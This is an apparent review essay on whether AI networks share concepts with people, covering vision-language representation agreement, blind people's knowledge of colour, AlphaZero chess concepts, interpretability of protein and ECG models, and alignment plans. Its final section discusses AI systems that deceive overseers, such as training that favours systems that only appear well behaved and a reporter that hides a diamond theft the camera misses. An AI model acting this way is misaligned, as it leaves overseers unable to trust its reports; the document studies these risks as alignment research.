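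They also distinguish missing information from differences in how networks organise information. Short captions leave out much of a picture, and longer ones raised agreement, as Huh and colleagues' ceiling implies. But agreement stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, still well below the level between two networks of the same modality, so they attribute the remaining gap to organisation. The training objective may explain some of that remaining gap, since predicting the next word also rewards a language model for recording the wording.

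### Newer models and multiple captions

Huh and colleagues expected stronger language models to agree more with vision models. To check this, Koepke and colleagues fitted the trend to the 19 original language models and used it to predict the scores of 36 newer ones, on the original sample of 1,024 pictures. Agreement had levelled off on tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, where the predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued for the neighbour score but not for CKA or the ranking score.

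Fine-tuning didn't cause the newer models to depart from the trend, since models without it also departed. But the only vision models tested were four sizes of DINOv2, so the experiment can't show what happens when both the vision and language models improve. The choice of pictures also affects how far vision and language models agree. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) raises or lowers this agreement by selecting pictures according to how far vision models agree about each one.

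The original test paired each picture with one caption, but a picture has many good captions and a caption fits many pictures. Koepke and colleagues used a collection with 11 captions for each photograph and another with 12 generated pictures for each text. As they added the extra captions and pictures, the neighbour score fell from 0.110 to 0.008 in the first collection and from 0.119 to 0.012 in the second. CKA and the ranking score hardly changed.

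Measured agreement drops because, once a photograph has 11 captions, the nearest neighbours of one caption are the other ten, while the photograph's neighbours are still other photographs. The first version of the paper left open whether this drop reflected real disagreement. The later version attributes it to the protocol, because the overall arrangements agree as well as before. However, it attributes the drop in large collections to the representations themselves, because networks of the same modality don't show it.

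Koepke and colleagues describe the result with a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. An animal's *Umwelt* is the world as it perceives it through its own senses, which is largely warmth for a tick and largely echoes for a bat. In their view, vision and language networks have overlapping *Umwelten* rather than a shared picture of reality.

### People who have never seen

People born blind lack one sense but share a language, a culture and most everyday tasks with sighted people. The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow and still believe that yellow was a texture.

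Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested what blind people do learn. They gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the animals by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The table gives the correlations between the resulting groupings:

| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group |
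|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Few people have felt a shark or a giraffe, so touch can't explain much of the agreement between blind and sighted people about shape. If blind people were remembering what others had told them, they should agree most with sighted people about whatever is easiest to describe. But the two groups disagreed most about colour, which sighted participants described much more consistently than texture or shape.

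Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Knowing that a robin is a bird, for example, they can infer that it has feathers and wings. Blind participants correctly treated bats as having the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. An animal's kind is a poor guide to its colour, however. Sighted participants grouped pigs with flamingos because both are pink, a similarity that nothing else about the two animals suggests. Blind participants' colour groups partly followed evolutionary relatedness (a correlation of 0.21), while sighted participants' groups did not (0.03).

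Another explanation for the result on colour is that people may seldom mention an animal's colour in conversation, even though they can easily name it when asked. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied to Kim and colleagues that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If they are right, the experiment shows that ordinary talk lacks these facts, and blind people might well remember descriptions when they hear them.

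Agreement also weakened for finer distinctions. Blind and sighted people ordered animals by size almost identically on average, but individual blind people separated fewer pairs. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups placed elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows. Networks for pictures and networks for text also agreed best about broad distinctions.

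### What language conveys about colour

The *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

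People born blind can also reason about the colours of particular things. The National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021) describes a study in which they understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They made similar inferences about new objects when they knew only the category. Barratt, who reported on the study for the British Psychological Society, thinks this knowledge almost certainly comes from language.

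People can also use an object's purpose to judge how many colours it has. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people to estimate how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects has. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. An individual blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with the sighted average, compared with 0.72 for an individual sighted person. Both groups gave higher estimates for objects when colour was useful to their purpose. When asked about the fairy-tale book, a sighted participant mentioned the ones at home, while a blind participant explained that colours attract children's attention.

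People can know a fact about colour without using it. In an earlier study, most blind people could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they did not use colour when they sorted them into groups. A test that only asks for the colour of a strawberry would miss this. Blind and sighted people differ less when both can touch the objects. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people used gestures less often than sighted people to represent animals and objects too large to handle, but just as often for objects people can handle.

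Some differences between blind and sighted people have causes other than eyesight. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that the two groups' similarity judgements differed more for birds and mammals than for places such as swamps and bays. But sighted people in industrial societies compare animals largely by appearance, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and habitat. A sighted birdwatcher might therefore also disagree with sighted city dwellers. The brains of the blind participants still had areas specialised for living things, so losing the main source of information about animals had not removed the broad category.

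People who have never seen a colour learn colour categories from conversation. Macaques are the opposite case, since their eyes and early visual processing encode colour as ours do but they have no language. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, found that the monkeys had no colour categories in common. One monkey had a private category, which suggests that the animals can form categories but need something like language to settle on the same ones.

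Sight and touch can also connect without words. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. Huh and colleagues expect that such a person could not do so immediately but would soon be able to match what they saw to what they had felt. They cite evidence that blind children who gained sight learned this quickly. A translation between two senses can therefore exist before the learner knows it, much as Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that a translation exists without specifying it.

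### Language models without senses

A blind person can still touch, hear and smell, whereas a language model trained only on text has no senses. Hauptman and colleagues gave their questions to a text-only version of GPT-4. Its estimates correlated at about 0.50 with those of individual people, whether blind or sighted, so text contains much of the relevant information.

In a finer comparison, the researchers calculated how many more colours one object in each pair had than the other. GPT-4's differences correlated at 0.60 with blind people's but at only 0.23 with sighted people's. With 30 pairs, the weaker correlation could be chance. Blind and sighted people correlated at 0.51. GPT-4 had never seen an instruction manual, but it explained its estimate for them by writing "Most I've seen usually have a base color". Sighted people typically write sentences like this, so a model's explanation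 is poor evidence about where its knowledge came from.

Xu and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people over a wider range of concepts and found that the models recover non-sensory features better than sensory ones. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, language models had trouble judging how strongly people associate a word with each sense or with bodily action. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see such models as a way to separate what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses.

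Other researchers later fine-tuned models on some of the human ratings, and the models performed substantially better. The models may already have had the sensory knowledge and only needed to learn how to express it as a rating. Or the ratings may have supplied that knowledge, because each one is a report from someone with senses. In that case, the models would resemble Balestriero and LeCun's text network, which received visual information through machine-written captions.

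### Which abstractions cross between senses

An abstraction can cross from one sense to another in several ways, and each breaks down in different cases:

| Route | What crosses | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both senses register it | Shape, between sight and touch | Whatever only one sense registers, such as colour |
| People describe it | Which colours are similar | Details that people seldom mention |
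| The learner infers it from other knowledge | A robin's feathers, a fairy-tale book's many colours | Exceptions, such as the shared pink of pigs and flamingos |

All three can apply to the doctor and the network. Fluid in the lungs shows on an X-ray as a white haze, and a doctor can hear it as crackling through a stethoscope, so both can form the abstraction without communicating. Pain doesn't show on an X-ray, so a network can learn about it only if its training includes what patients said. If a network has learned from such reports that broken ribs hurt, it can infer pain from a new X-ray of a broken rib.

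Exceptions are therefore the most useful cases for an auditor, who could collect cases of patients who reported severe pain despite normal-looking scans and patients who felt little pain from a broken rib. If the network also receives the patients' notes, its pain estimates should change when the notes contradict the scan. If the estimates still follow the diagnosis, the network is using the diagnosis as a substitute for pain, much as blind participants partly sorted animals by kind when asked about colour.

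For ordinary cases, the auditor should compare scans within a single diagnosis as well as across diagnoses. The standard should be the agreement between a doctor who examines the patients and one who sees only the scans. If these doctors disagree as much as the network and the examining doctor do, the gap probably comes from information missing from the scans, and a better network would not close it.

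## When an AI has data or sensors that humans lack

An X-ray network lacks the information a doctor gets from examining a patient, but it may have learned from more scans than a doctor could view in a lifetime, or from machines whose raw output no doctor reads. In such cases people and the AI can still share concepts, but translation may work in only one direction.

### Two shared bits

Suppose two distant places always have the same temperature T, hot or cold, and the same magnetic polarity M, north or south. T and M are independent, and each is equally likely to take either value, so each carries one bit. People can measure only T, while an AI system measures both. The latent variable that explains everything the observer measures is therefore T for people and the pair (T, M) for the AI system.

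By Wentworth and Lorell's measure, the uncertainty that remains about each latent variable for someone who knows the other is

H(T | T, M) = 0 bits, but H(T, M | T) = H(M) = 1 bit.

The AI's latent variable determines the human one exactly, but the temperature alone does not determine the polarity.

The translation theorem gives the same numbers. People and the AI agree about the temperature readings at both places, so the human latent variable translates perfectly. Translating in the other direction requires observables that include polarity. T then no longer mediates, because the two polarities match even when the temperature is known, which leaves one bit of connection unexplained. The AI's latent variable is perfectly redundant, so the theorem's bound, ε_med + 2ε_red, is 1 + 0 = 1 bit, which equals the gap.

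Once people can read M at both places with a magnetometer, their latent variable is (T, M), like the AI's, and each latent variable determines the other.

The gap is a full bit only if M is independent of T. If the polarity matched the temperature 90% of the time, people could usually guess it from the temperature, and the gap would be only 0.47 bits. The example also assumes that the readings are perfect and that M affects something a device can convert into a form people can perceive.

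Like the theorem, the example doesn't account for the work of finding the translation. Suppose the AI stores each of the four combinations under an arbitrary code. People can learn which codes mean hot by watching them alongside a thermometer, and they will need about eight readings on average to see all four. A latent variable of 20 independent bits, stored the same way, has about a million codes, and seeing them all would take about 15 million readings. Trained networks usually store information in a more orderly way than this.

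People would also notice that the AI has two codes for hot. They would know that it distinguishes two kinds of hot place, but not that the difference is magnetic. Researchers are often in this position when they find an unfamiliar feature in a real network.

### Building instruments and learning on demand

Wentworth replied to Soto that general learners can pick up new abstractions when they need them. That may take new instruments. People can't see infrared light, for example, but they built thermal cameras that can find heat leaking from a house.

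Wentworth compares such learners to players who find out only late in a game what they need to do to win. Until then, it makes sense for them to gather resources and information and to build tools that would help with almost any goal. He thinks that people are general learners in this sense, that any AI system capable enough to be dangerous would be too, and that both could learn basically any natural abstraction.

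General learners can also infer what they can't observe. Biologists knew that each species of tree has a characteristic DNA sequence, and had a concept of it, well before they could read one. The sequence fits Wentworth's idea that abstractions summarise what matters far away, even though it is hidden inside the tree, because trees of one species that grow far apart inherited nearly the same sequence from common ancestors. The many cells of a single tree also share it. Inferring the sequence before anyone could read it is like working out, in the example of the two bits, that the places have a second property in common before anyone has invented the magnetometer.

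People usually have the instruments to observe what today's AI systems sense, because people built the sensors and can display the readings. More often, they lack the time to look at so many readings or the ability to see the pattern in them.

The time needed is therefore a serious objection to Wentworth's reply. More than fifty years passed between the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 and the first complete genome of a tree, a poplar, in 2006. People who must decide whether to trust an AI system may have only days. People who can learn any one abstraction might also be unable to learn thousands, and Wentworth himself says the world is too big for him to track every object in it. Memory is another limit. A concept might combine hundreds of weak signals, so a person could understand what it is for and still need a computer to apply it.

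Learning may also depend on the order in which it happens. Learners design each new instrument using concepts they already have, so those that begin with different senses may build different instruments and then look for different things. Soto thought these differences would mostly disappear as the learners extended their senses, though some might remain.

Neither calculated how large the remaining differences would be or how long the learning would take. Without such numbers, the reply is hard to test, because whenever people fail to learn a concept, a defender can say that it wasn't natural or that they needed more time. Experiments in chess, biology and medicine provide some measurements.

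### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. It sees the same board as a human player but has experience of games that people never played, so researchers can use it to study learning on demand without the complication of extra sensors.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy from deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien. That may be too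 strong, because failing to find human concepts in a layer doesn't show what is there instead, or whether people could learn it.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn it. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had explored, and searched for a direction v in its representations such that

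v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's representation after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a worse one. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose one with as few large entries as possible. Each such direction is a candidate concept, something that increases along the better plan. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

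They then applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than games between human grandmasters, which removed 27.1% of the remainder and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no verbal explanation and didn't know which concept a puzzle belonged to.

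| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen and still come out ahead. Without the pawn on h6, White would be lost. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses, but not about using the idea this way.

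The results are encouraging but weak. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The study also had no control group, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues say that differences in puzzle difficulty may have affected the scores. The correct answer was always AlphaZero's move, so the study measures how well people learned to agree with AlphaZero.

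The filters also make it hard to generalise. Many rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the 97.6% isn't an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that another learner had already learned from examples.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes an experiment on a different task that did have a control group. In some populations, the first generation of learners could watch machine players that had discovered a good strategy, which involved deliberately accepting losses. In the others, they could learn only from people. Each later generation learned from the one before. The populations that started with machines earned an estimated 405 points more in the first generation and 229 more in the fourth, which had no direct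 contact with the machines. People can therefore keep a machine's discovery and pass it on, at least when it is simple enough to put into words. The chess concepts may not meet that condition, since Schut and colleagues doubted that their descriptions fully captured them.

Teaching can also fail when the concept isn't strange. In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie distinguished three levels of machine learning. A weak learner only improves its predictions, a strong one also states what it has learned in symbols, and an ultra-strong one teaches people well enough to improve their performance. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested the third level with a strategy for choosing informative examples. Some people practised on electrical circuits alone, while others had either explanations generated with a language model or short explanations by experts. They all then tried two related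 kinds of problem. The generated explanations were not good enough to teach the strategy. Experts could explain it, so the failure can't mean that people were unable to understand the concept.

### Features in protein and genome models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Protein language models learn from enormous numbers of these strings. People can read the same strings, but can't hold that many in mind at once.

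Researchers use sparse autoencoders to split a model's representations into features, then compare the features with Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins annotated with their known parts and functions. They can check whether each feature matches an annotation or whether each annotation matches a feature.

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the features of a model with 3 billion parameters captured 233 (49%) of 476 concepts that biologists use. The features of a model with 8 million parameters captured only 15–20% of them.

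Starting from the features gives lower percentages. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that learned to fold proteins. In one version, 13.7% of the features matched a known label, so most had no known counterpart. The match rate was 21.3% for the protein model that supplies the language model's input, and 1.1% for an untrained set of features, which is the rate to expect without learning. These studies used different models and matching rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

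An unmatched feature may not be a new concept, however. If Swiss-Prot lacks an annotation, the comparison counts the feature as a mismatch even when it is right. Catalogues can also have few entries. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the main database of short functional patterns in proteins contained only about 350 of them in 2025. Some unmatched features may instead be products of the autoencoder that don't affect the model's predictions. *RumiFold* didn't add or remove features to test this.

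Language models can describe every feature. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) used a set of 16,384 features from a large protein model, all of which GPT-5 agents had described. The agents assigned 2,984 to sites where other molecules bind and 1,189 to catalysis. But a description is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. At an hour per feature, one expert would need about eight working years to check the whole set, which covers just one layer of one model.

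*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for genome models, tested one such label. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, had associated one of its features with prophages, which are viral genes inserted into a bacterium's genome. On the benchmark's genomes, the feature sometimes marked prophages cleanly, but at other times it was noisy or responded to something else. It scored 0.636 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on the same model. So the label was useful, but the feature doesn't exactly match biologists' concept of a prophage.

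Experiments can help people learn from a model's feature that matches no concept they have. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examined a model that predicts how much heat nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, can withstand. Some features picked out parts that biologists already knew were stabilising, as well as amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. A laboratory can replace one of those amino acids and measure whether the fragment falls apart at a lower temperature. Experts had to interpret each feature by hand, which is slow, but they didn't need a new sense to do it.

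### Medical signals that models detected first

Doctors have used electrocardiograms (ECGs) to record the heart's electrical activity for over a century, and many people die of sudden cardiac arrest after an ECG that looked unremarkable. In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 262,554 ECGs from one region of Sweden, linked to death certificates. They tested it on patients whose data they had locked away until a journal provisionally accepted the paper. Given one ECG from a patient who died suddenly within a year and one from a patient who did not, the network rated the first as higher risk 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

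The 2.2% of recordings that the network rated riskiest came from patients with a 7.0% chance of sudden cardiac death within a year. The rate was 4.6% for patients flagged by the usual test, an ultrasound measure of how well the heart pumps. That test had not flagged 86% of the network's high-risk group.

The researchers at first couldn't say what the network had found. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a prediction, showed where the signal was but not what it looked like. So they trained a second network to generate ECGs, and used it to change a real low-risk recording step by step until the first network rated it high-risk. Some of the changes were known signs of heart disease. One was new, as far as the researchers know. In one of the twelve views of the heart, the main spike of the heartbeat ended in a slurred slope instead of a sharp drop.

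People can see this shape once they know where to look, and a simple formula captures part of it:

(1/n) · Σ |Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ|,

which is the average change in voltage between successive readings from the top of the spike to its end. Low values mean a gentler slope and a higher risk. This measure, together with a similar one for how quickly the slope itself changes, predicted sudden death in Sweden and dangerous heart rhythms in the United States. In Taiwan the effect was about as large but not statistically significant, probably because the sample was smaller.

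Obermeyer and colleagues suggest the cause is fibrosis, a build-up of tissue that doesn't conduct electricity and so scatters the signal. Among the few patients who had MRI scans, those at high risk more often had faint signs of fibrosis, but the researchers call this explanation speculative. The formula doesn't capture everything the network uses. Even so, in one project, the researchers went from a prediction nobody could explain to a shape doctors can see and measure, and a possible cause they can test.

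In one case, doctors learned to see the new signal themselves. Networks can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, while ophthalmologists do no better than chance. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network to find retinal features that differ between the sexes, then taught those features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than 31 non-experts. Afterwards, their scores rose by 2.6 standard deviations, a very large effect.

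They may not have learned everything such networks can detect. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results for comparison. The network behind the lessons was trained on 3,306 images and could tell a man's eye from a woman's in 73% of random pairs. Another, trained on nearly 1.8 million images, could do so in 97%. Nobody knows whether people could learn whatever else the second network detected.

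In a third case, the signal came from an instrument whose raw output no doctor could read unaided. Pleiades, a model trained on DNA sequences and the chemical tags attached to DNA, can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, traces most of this ability to nine features. All nine closely tracked fragment length, whereas earlier Alzheimer's research had concentrated on the chemical tags.

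Goodfire then built a simple classifier from fragment lengths alone. On 25 people from a separate study, it ranked a random patient above a random healthy person 78% of the time, against 55% for a classifier based on the tags. With so few people, the uncertainty is large (56–95% for lengths and 29–79% for tags), so the comparison doesn't establish that lengths work better. Goodfire also warns that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. The translation succeeded in that people now know what the model measures, but they don't yet know whether it is a sign of Alzheimer's.

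These cases support a limited version of Wentworth's reply. People looked at selected examples, generated recordings or simple measurements and learned part of what the models had found. But researchers tend to publish the concepts they managed to explain, so we can't use these successes to estimate what share of a model's concepts people could learn.

### A procedure for an unfamiliar concept

Suppose a network reading X-rays has a feature that no doctor recognises. An auditor should first delete the feature and check whether the network's diagnoses change. If they don't, the feature probably matters little for this task, though the network may have a backup for it. Judging by Goodfire's nine features, a single diagnosis may depend on few enough features to examine properly. The auditor can run four tests on those that matter.

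1. Try to predict the feature from what people already record, such as the patient's age, the size of the heart and the type of scanner. Many mysterious signals turn out to be familiar ones in combination. *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram* found that a network could detect sepsis and respiratory failure from ECGs, and that simple formulas based on conventional measurements explained much of this. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, known measurements of the retina identified young adults' sex with a score of 78%, on the same scale as the 97% of the best network. *PLM-eXplain* applies the idea to whole representations, splitting those of protein models into a part built from known properties and a part that holds the rest. If prediction fails, people may lack the information, as with M in the two-bit example, or they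 may have it but not the right way to combine it. Chess players see the whole board, so for them it can only be the second.

2. Look for an instrument that measures the feature without using the network. For the X-ray network, this might be a blood test, a more detailed scan or a tissue sample. If nothing tracks the feature, it may be an artefact of the scanner or of how the hospital chose its patients. It may also be real but spread over many small effects, with no single cause to measure. In either case, people have only the network's own reading to go by and can't tell when it is wrong.

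3. Teach the feature to doctors with examples, then ask them to predict its value on scans they haven't seen. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes this test for any concept that a machine computes, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds a harder one, whether the people taught can solve problems that they couldn't solve before. A control group should practise for as long on the same scans without being told the feature's values. If the doctors don't improve, the concept may be too complex for them, but the lessons may also have been poor or too short. Training a second network on the same examples helps to separate these explanations. If it learns the feature and the doctors don't, the examples contained enough information.

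4. Check both the feature and the doctors' understanding of it on new cases, preferably from hospitals with different scanners and patients. If the feature no longer predicts illness there, it was tied to the original data. If it still does but the doctors can no longer predict the feature, they learned something that only resembled it in the first hospital. The prophage label had a similar weakness, since it described the feature well in some genomes and badly in others.

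## Which alignment plans survive if convergence is conditional

Several plans for aligning AI systems depend on concepts that the systems share with people. The plans differ in which concepts must be shared and in who has to translate between the system's concepts and people's, so a failure of convergence that ruins one plan may hardly affect another.

### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asks whether ordinary training might produce an aligned system without any special method. He first considers a system that only learns to predict. If it simulated every molecule in a crowd, it could predict everything the people did. Their values would be implicit in the simulation, but nobody would know how to locate them. Trained networks can't track every molecule, so they have to summarise. Many have a concept of a tree that researchers can read from a single neuron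 or direction in the network's activity. Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would represent human values about as simply.

He later explained that this estimate was about the things people care about, and raised it to at least 85%. On AXRP he gave clothes, windows and trees as examples. Hardly anyone cares about fluctuations in quantum fields, so knowing which abstractions people use would rule out most of the values a system might wrongly attribute to them. He is less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, because they can differ widely between cultures.

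Developers then train the system on data about what people want, such as ratings of its answers. Ratings are only a proxy, because raters sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right. Wentworth hopes the system will predict the ratings using its existing concept of what people want, since that is easier than modelling the raters. For this to work, the ratings must be good enough to pick out the concept but too noisy for the system to learn the raters' particular mistakes. He warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

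Some made-up numbers show how the window could open and close. Suppose that the system adopts whichever rule gives the shortest description of the ratings, counting the bits needed to specify the rule and to correct its errors:

| Rule for predicting a good rating | Extra bits to specify it | Ratings it predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The answer sounds helpful | 0 | 85% |
| The answer gives people what they want | 50 | 95% |
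| These particular raters will approve | 550 | 97% |

Correcting the errors takes 0.61, 0.29 and 0.19 bits per rating. "What people want" becomes the best rule after about 155 ratings, but "these raters will approve" overtakes it after about 5,400, so collecting more ratings than that would teach the wrong concept. Noise helps, as Wentworth suggests. If the raters also pressed the wrong button a fifth of the time, "what people want" would be the best rule from about 550 ratings to about 23,000.

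He gives this stage a 10–20% chance if the system already represents human values simply, and the whole plan about 10%. He thinks the most likely failure is deception, in a broad sense. Developers keep the systems that seem to behave well, which favours systems that are good at appearing to behave well, and the plan has no way to detect the deception. If the plan worked, the system would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values, and could design its successors without passing on an error that grows with each generation.

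The plan works only if the human concept can be recovered from the system's model in a way simple enough for training to find. People don't have to understand the rest of the model.

### Retargeting an AI's search

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes setting an AI's goal directly. It assumes that the AI has natural abstractions and that it plans with a general-purpose search, a process that can look for ways to reach any goal. Researchers would find the search and the AI's concept for what they want, then rewire the search to aim at that concept. The AI then couldn't end up with a different goal from the one they chose, though they might still choose a bad goal.

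In this plan, people have to express their goal in the AI's terms. They would do this by applying the translation from the AI's concepts to human ones in reverse, so the goal would cover every state of the AI's model that translates into the human state they asked for. In the two-bit example, a request for a hot place would leave the AI free to choose the magnetic polarity. That is harmless if people don't care about polarity, but they can't judge this until they know polarity exists.

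Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express in an AI's concepts than "human values". He doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* raises the related problem that an AI may have concepts for the things people care about, but only very fuzzy ones.

Commenters mostly disputed whether trained systems have such a search. One expected a system to consider perhaps ten plans and to do most of its work in proposing them. Another argued that if someone changed the goal of Stockfish, a chess program, to having as many pawns as possible, its shortcuts for recognising a winning position and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance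 is a helpful guide to any destination. He also pointed out that people constantly retarget themselves, and described a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and, at another time, ship books abroad before Christmas.

Both sides could be right about different skills. An AI given a new goal would keep its general planning ability but lose any skills it had learned only for the old goal. For this plan to work, the AI must therefore share a concept with people and also be competent at pursuing it.

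### Eliciting what an AI knows

A third plan is to get honest answers from an AI without changing its goals. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People choose actions whose predicted footage looks good. But the footage would still look good if a thief covered the lens with a picture of the diamond. The predictor must represent the trick somehow, or it couldn't predict the footage. People therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state, using cases they fully understand.

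Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each position in space, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". A reporter can search the positions for the diamond and convert the result into the human value. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator. Another reporter, the human simulator, takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would believe. Both give the same answers in every case that people understand, but only the direct translator reports a theft that the camera misses. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because its answers match the mistaken labels.

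Translation is needed only from the AI's concepts to human ones, and only for the questions people ask. An AI with extra sensors and thousands of unfamiliar concepts could still answer those questions. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which still holds when the other learner's latent variable contains extra information.

But the theorem doesn't establish how complicated the translation is, and that is the main obstacle. Developers could reward simple reporters, since a human simulator has to include a model of human reasoning while a translator is more like a dictionary. This works only while the dictionary is shorter than the model. If the predictor works with atoms or fields, the dictionary may become longer, and training will favor the simulator again. Convergence would keep the dictionary short, so the plan is harder without it, but not impossible.

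Christiano and colleagues doubt that an AI's concepts will differ from ours as neatly as atoms differ from solid objects. They worry more about messy differences, where parts of the AI's thinking match nothing that people would call an abstraction. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they didn't estimate how common such differences would be.

### Handing decisions to AIs

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when AIs could seriously harm them and they rely on the AIs not to. They hand over decisions when AIs choose what happens, even if a person formally approves each choice. A nonprofit's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie or disobey, but still reject the candidate because they would take the organisation in a different direction. Handing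 over trust therefore requires the AI to share concepts such as honesty and obedience and to act on them. Handing over decisions also requires it to share people's idea of what is worth achieving.

In February 2026, Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* set out a plan that would not require AIs to have a full set of human values. AIs would do nearly all the work of aligning their successors and managing the risks of AI, while people would keep control of long-run decisions such as how to govern the Earth. The AIs would stay corrigible, meaning they would let a chosen group of people correct them. The hope is that a good enough first system would make its successors better aligned, so small errors would shrink. The post estimates that such a system would have perhaps a more than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over rivals. That estimate assumes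 a good start, which the post describes as difficult, and hugely risky if rushed.

Redwood Research recommends handing work over to systems about as capable as top human experts, because more capable ones are harder to check. People could also hand over one task at a time and keep the tasks where the AI's judgement is poor. Going task by task makes sense if convergence is conditional, because a system may share human concepts for one kind of work and lack them for another.

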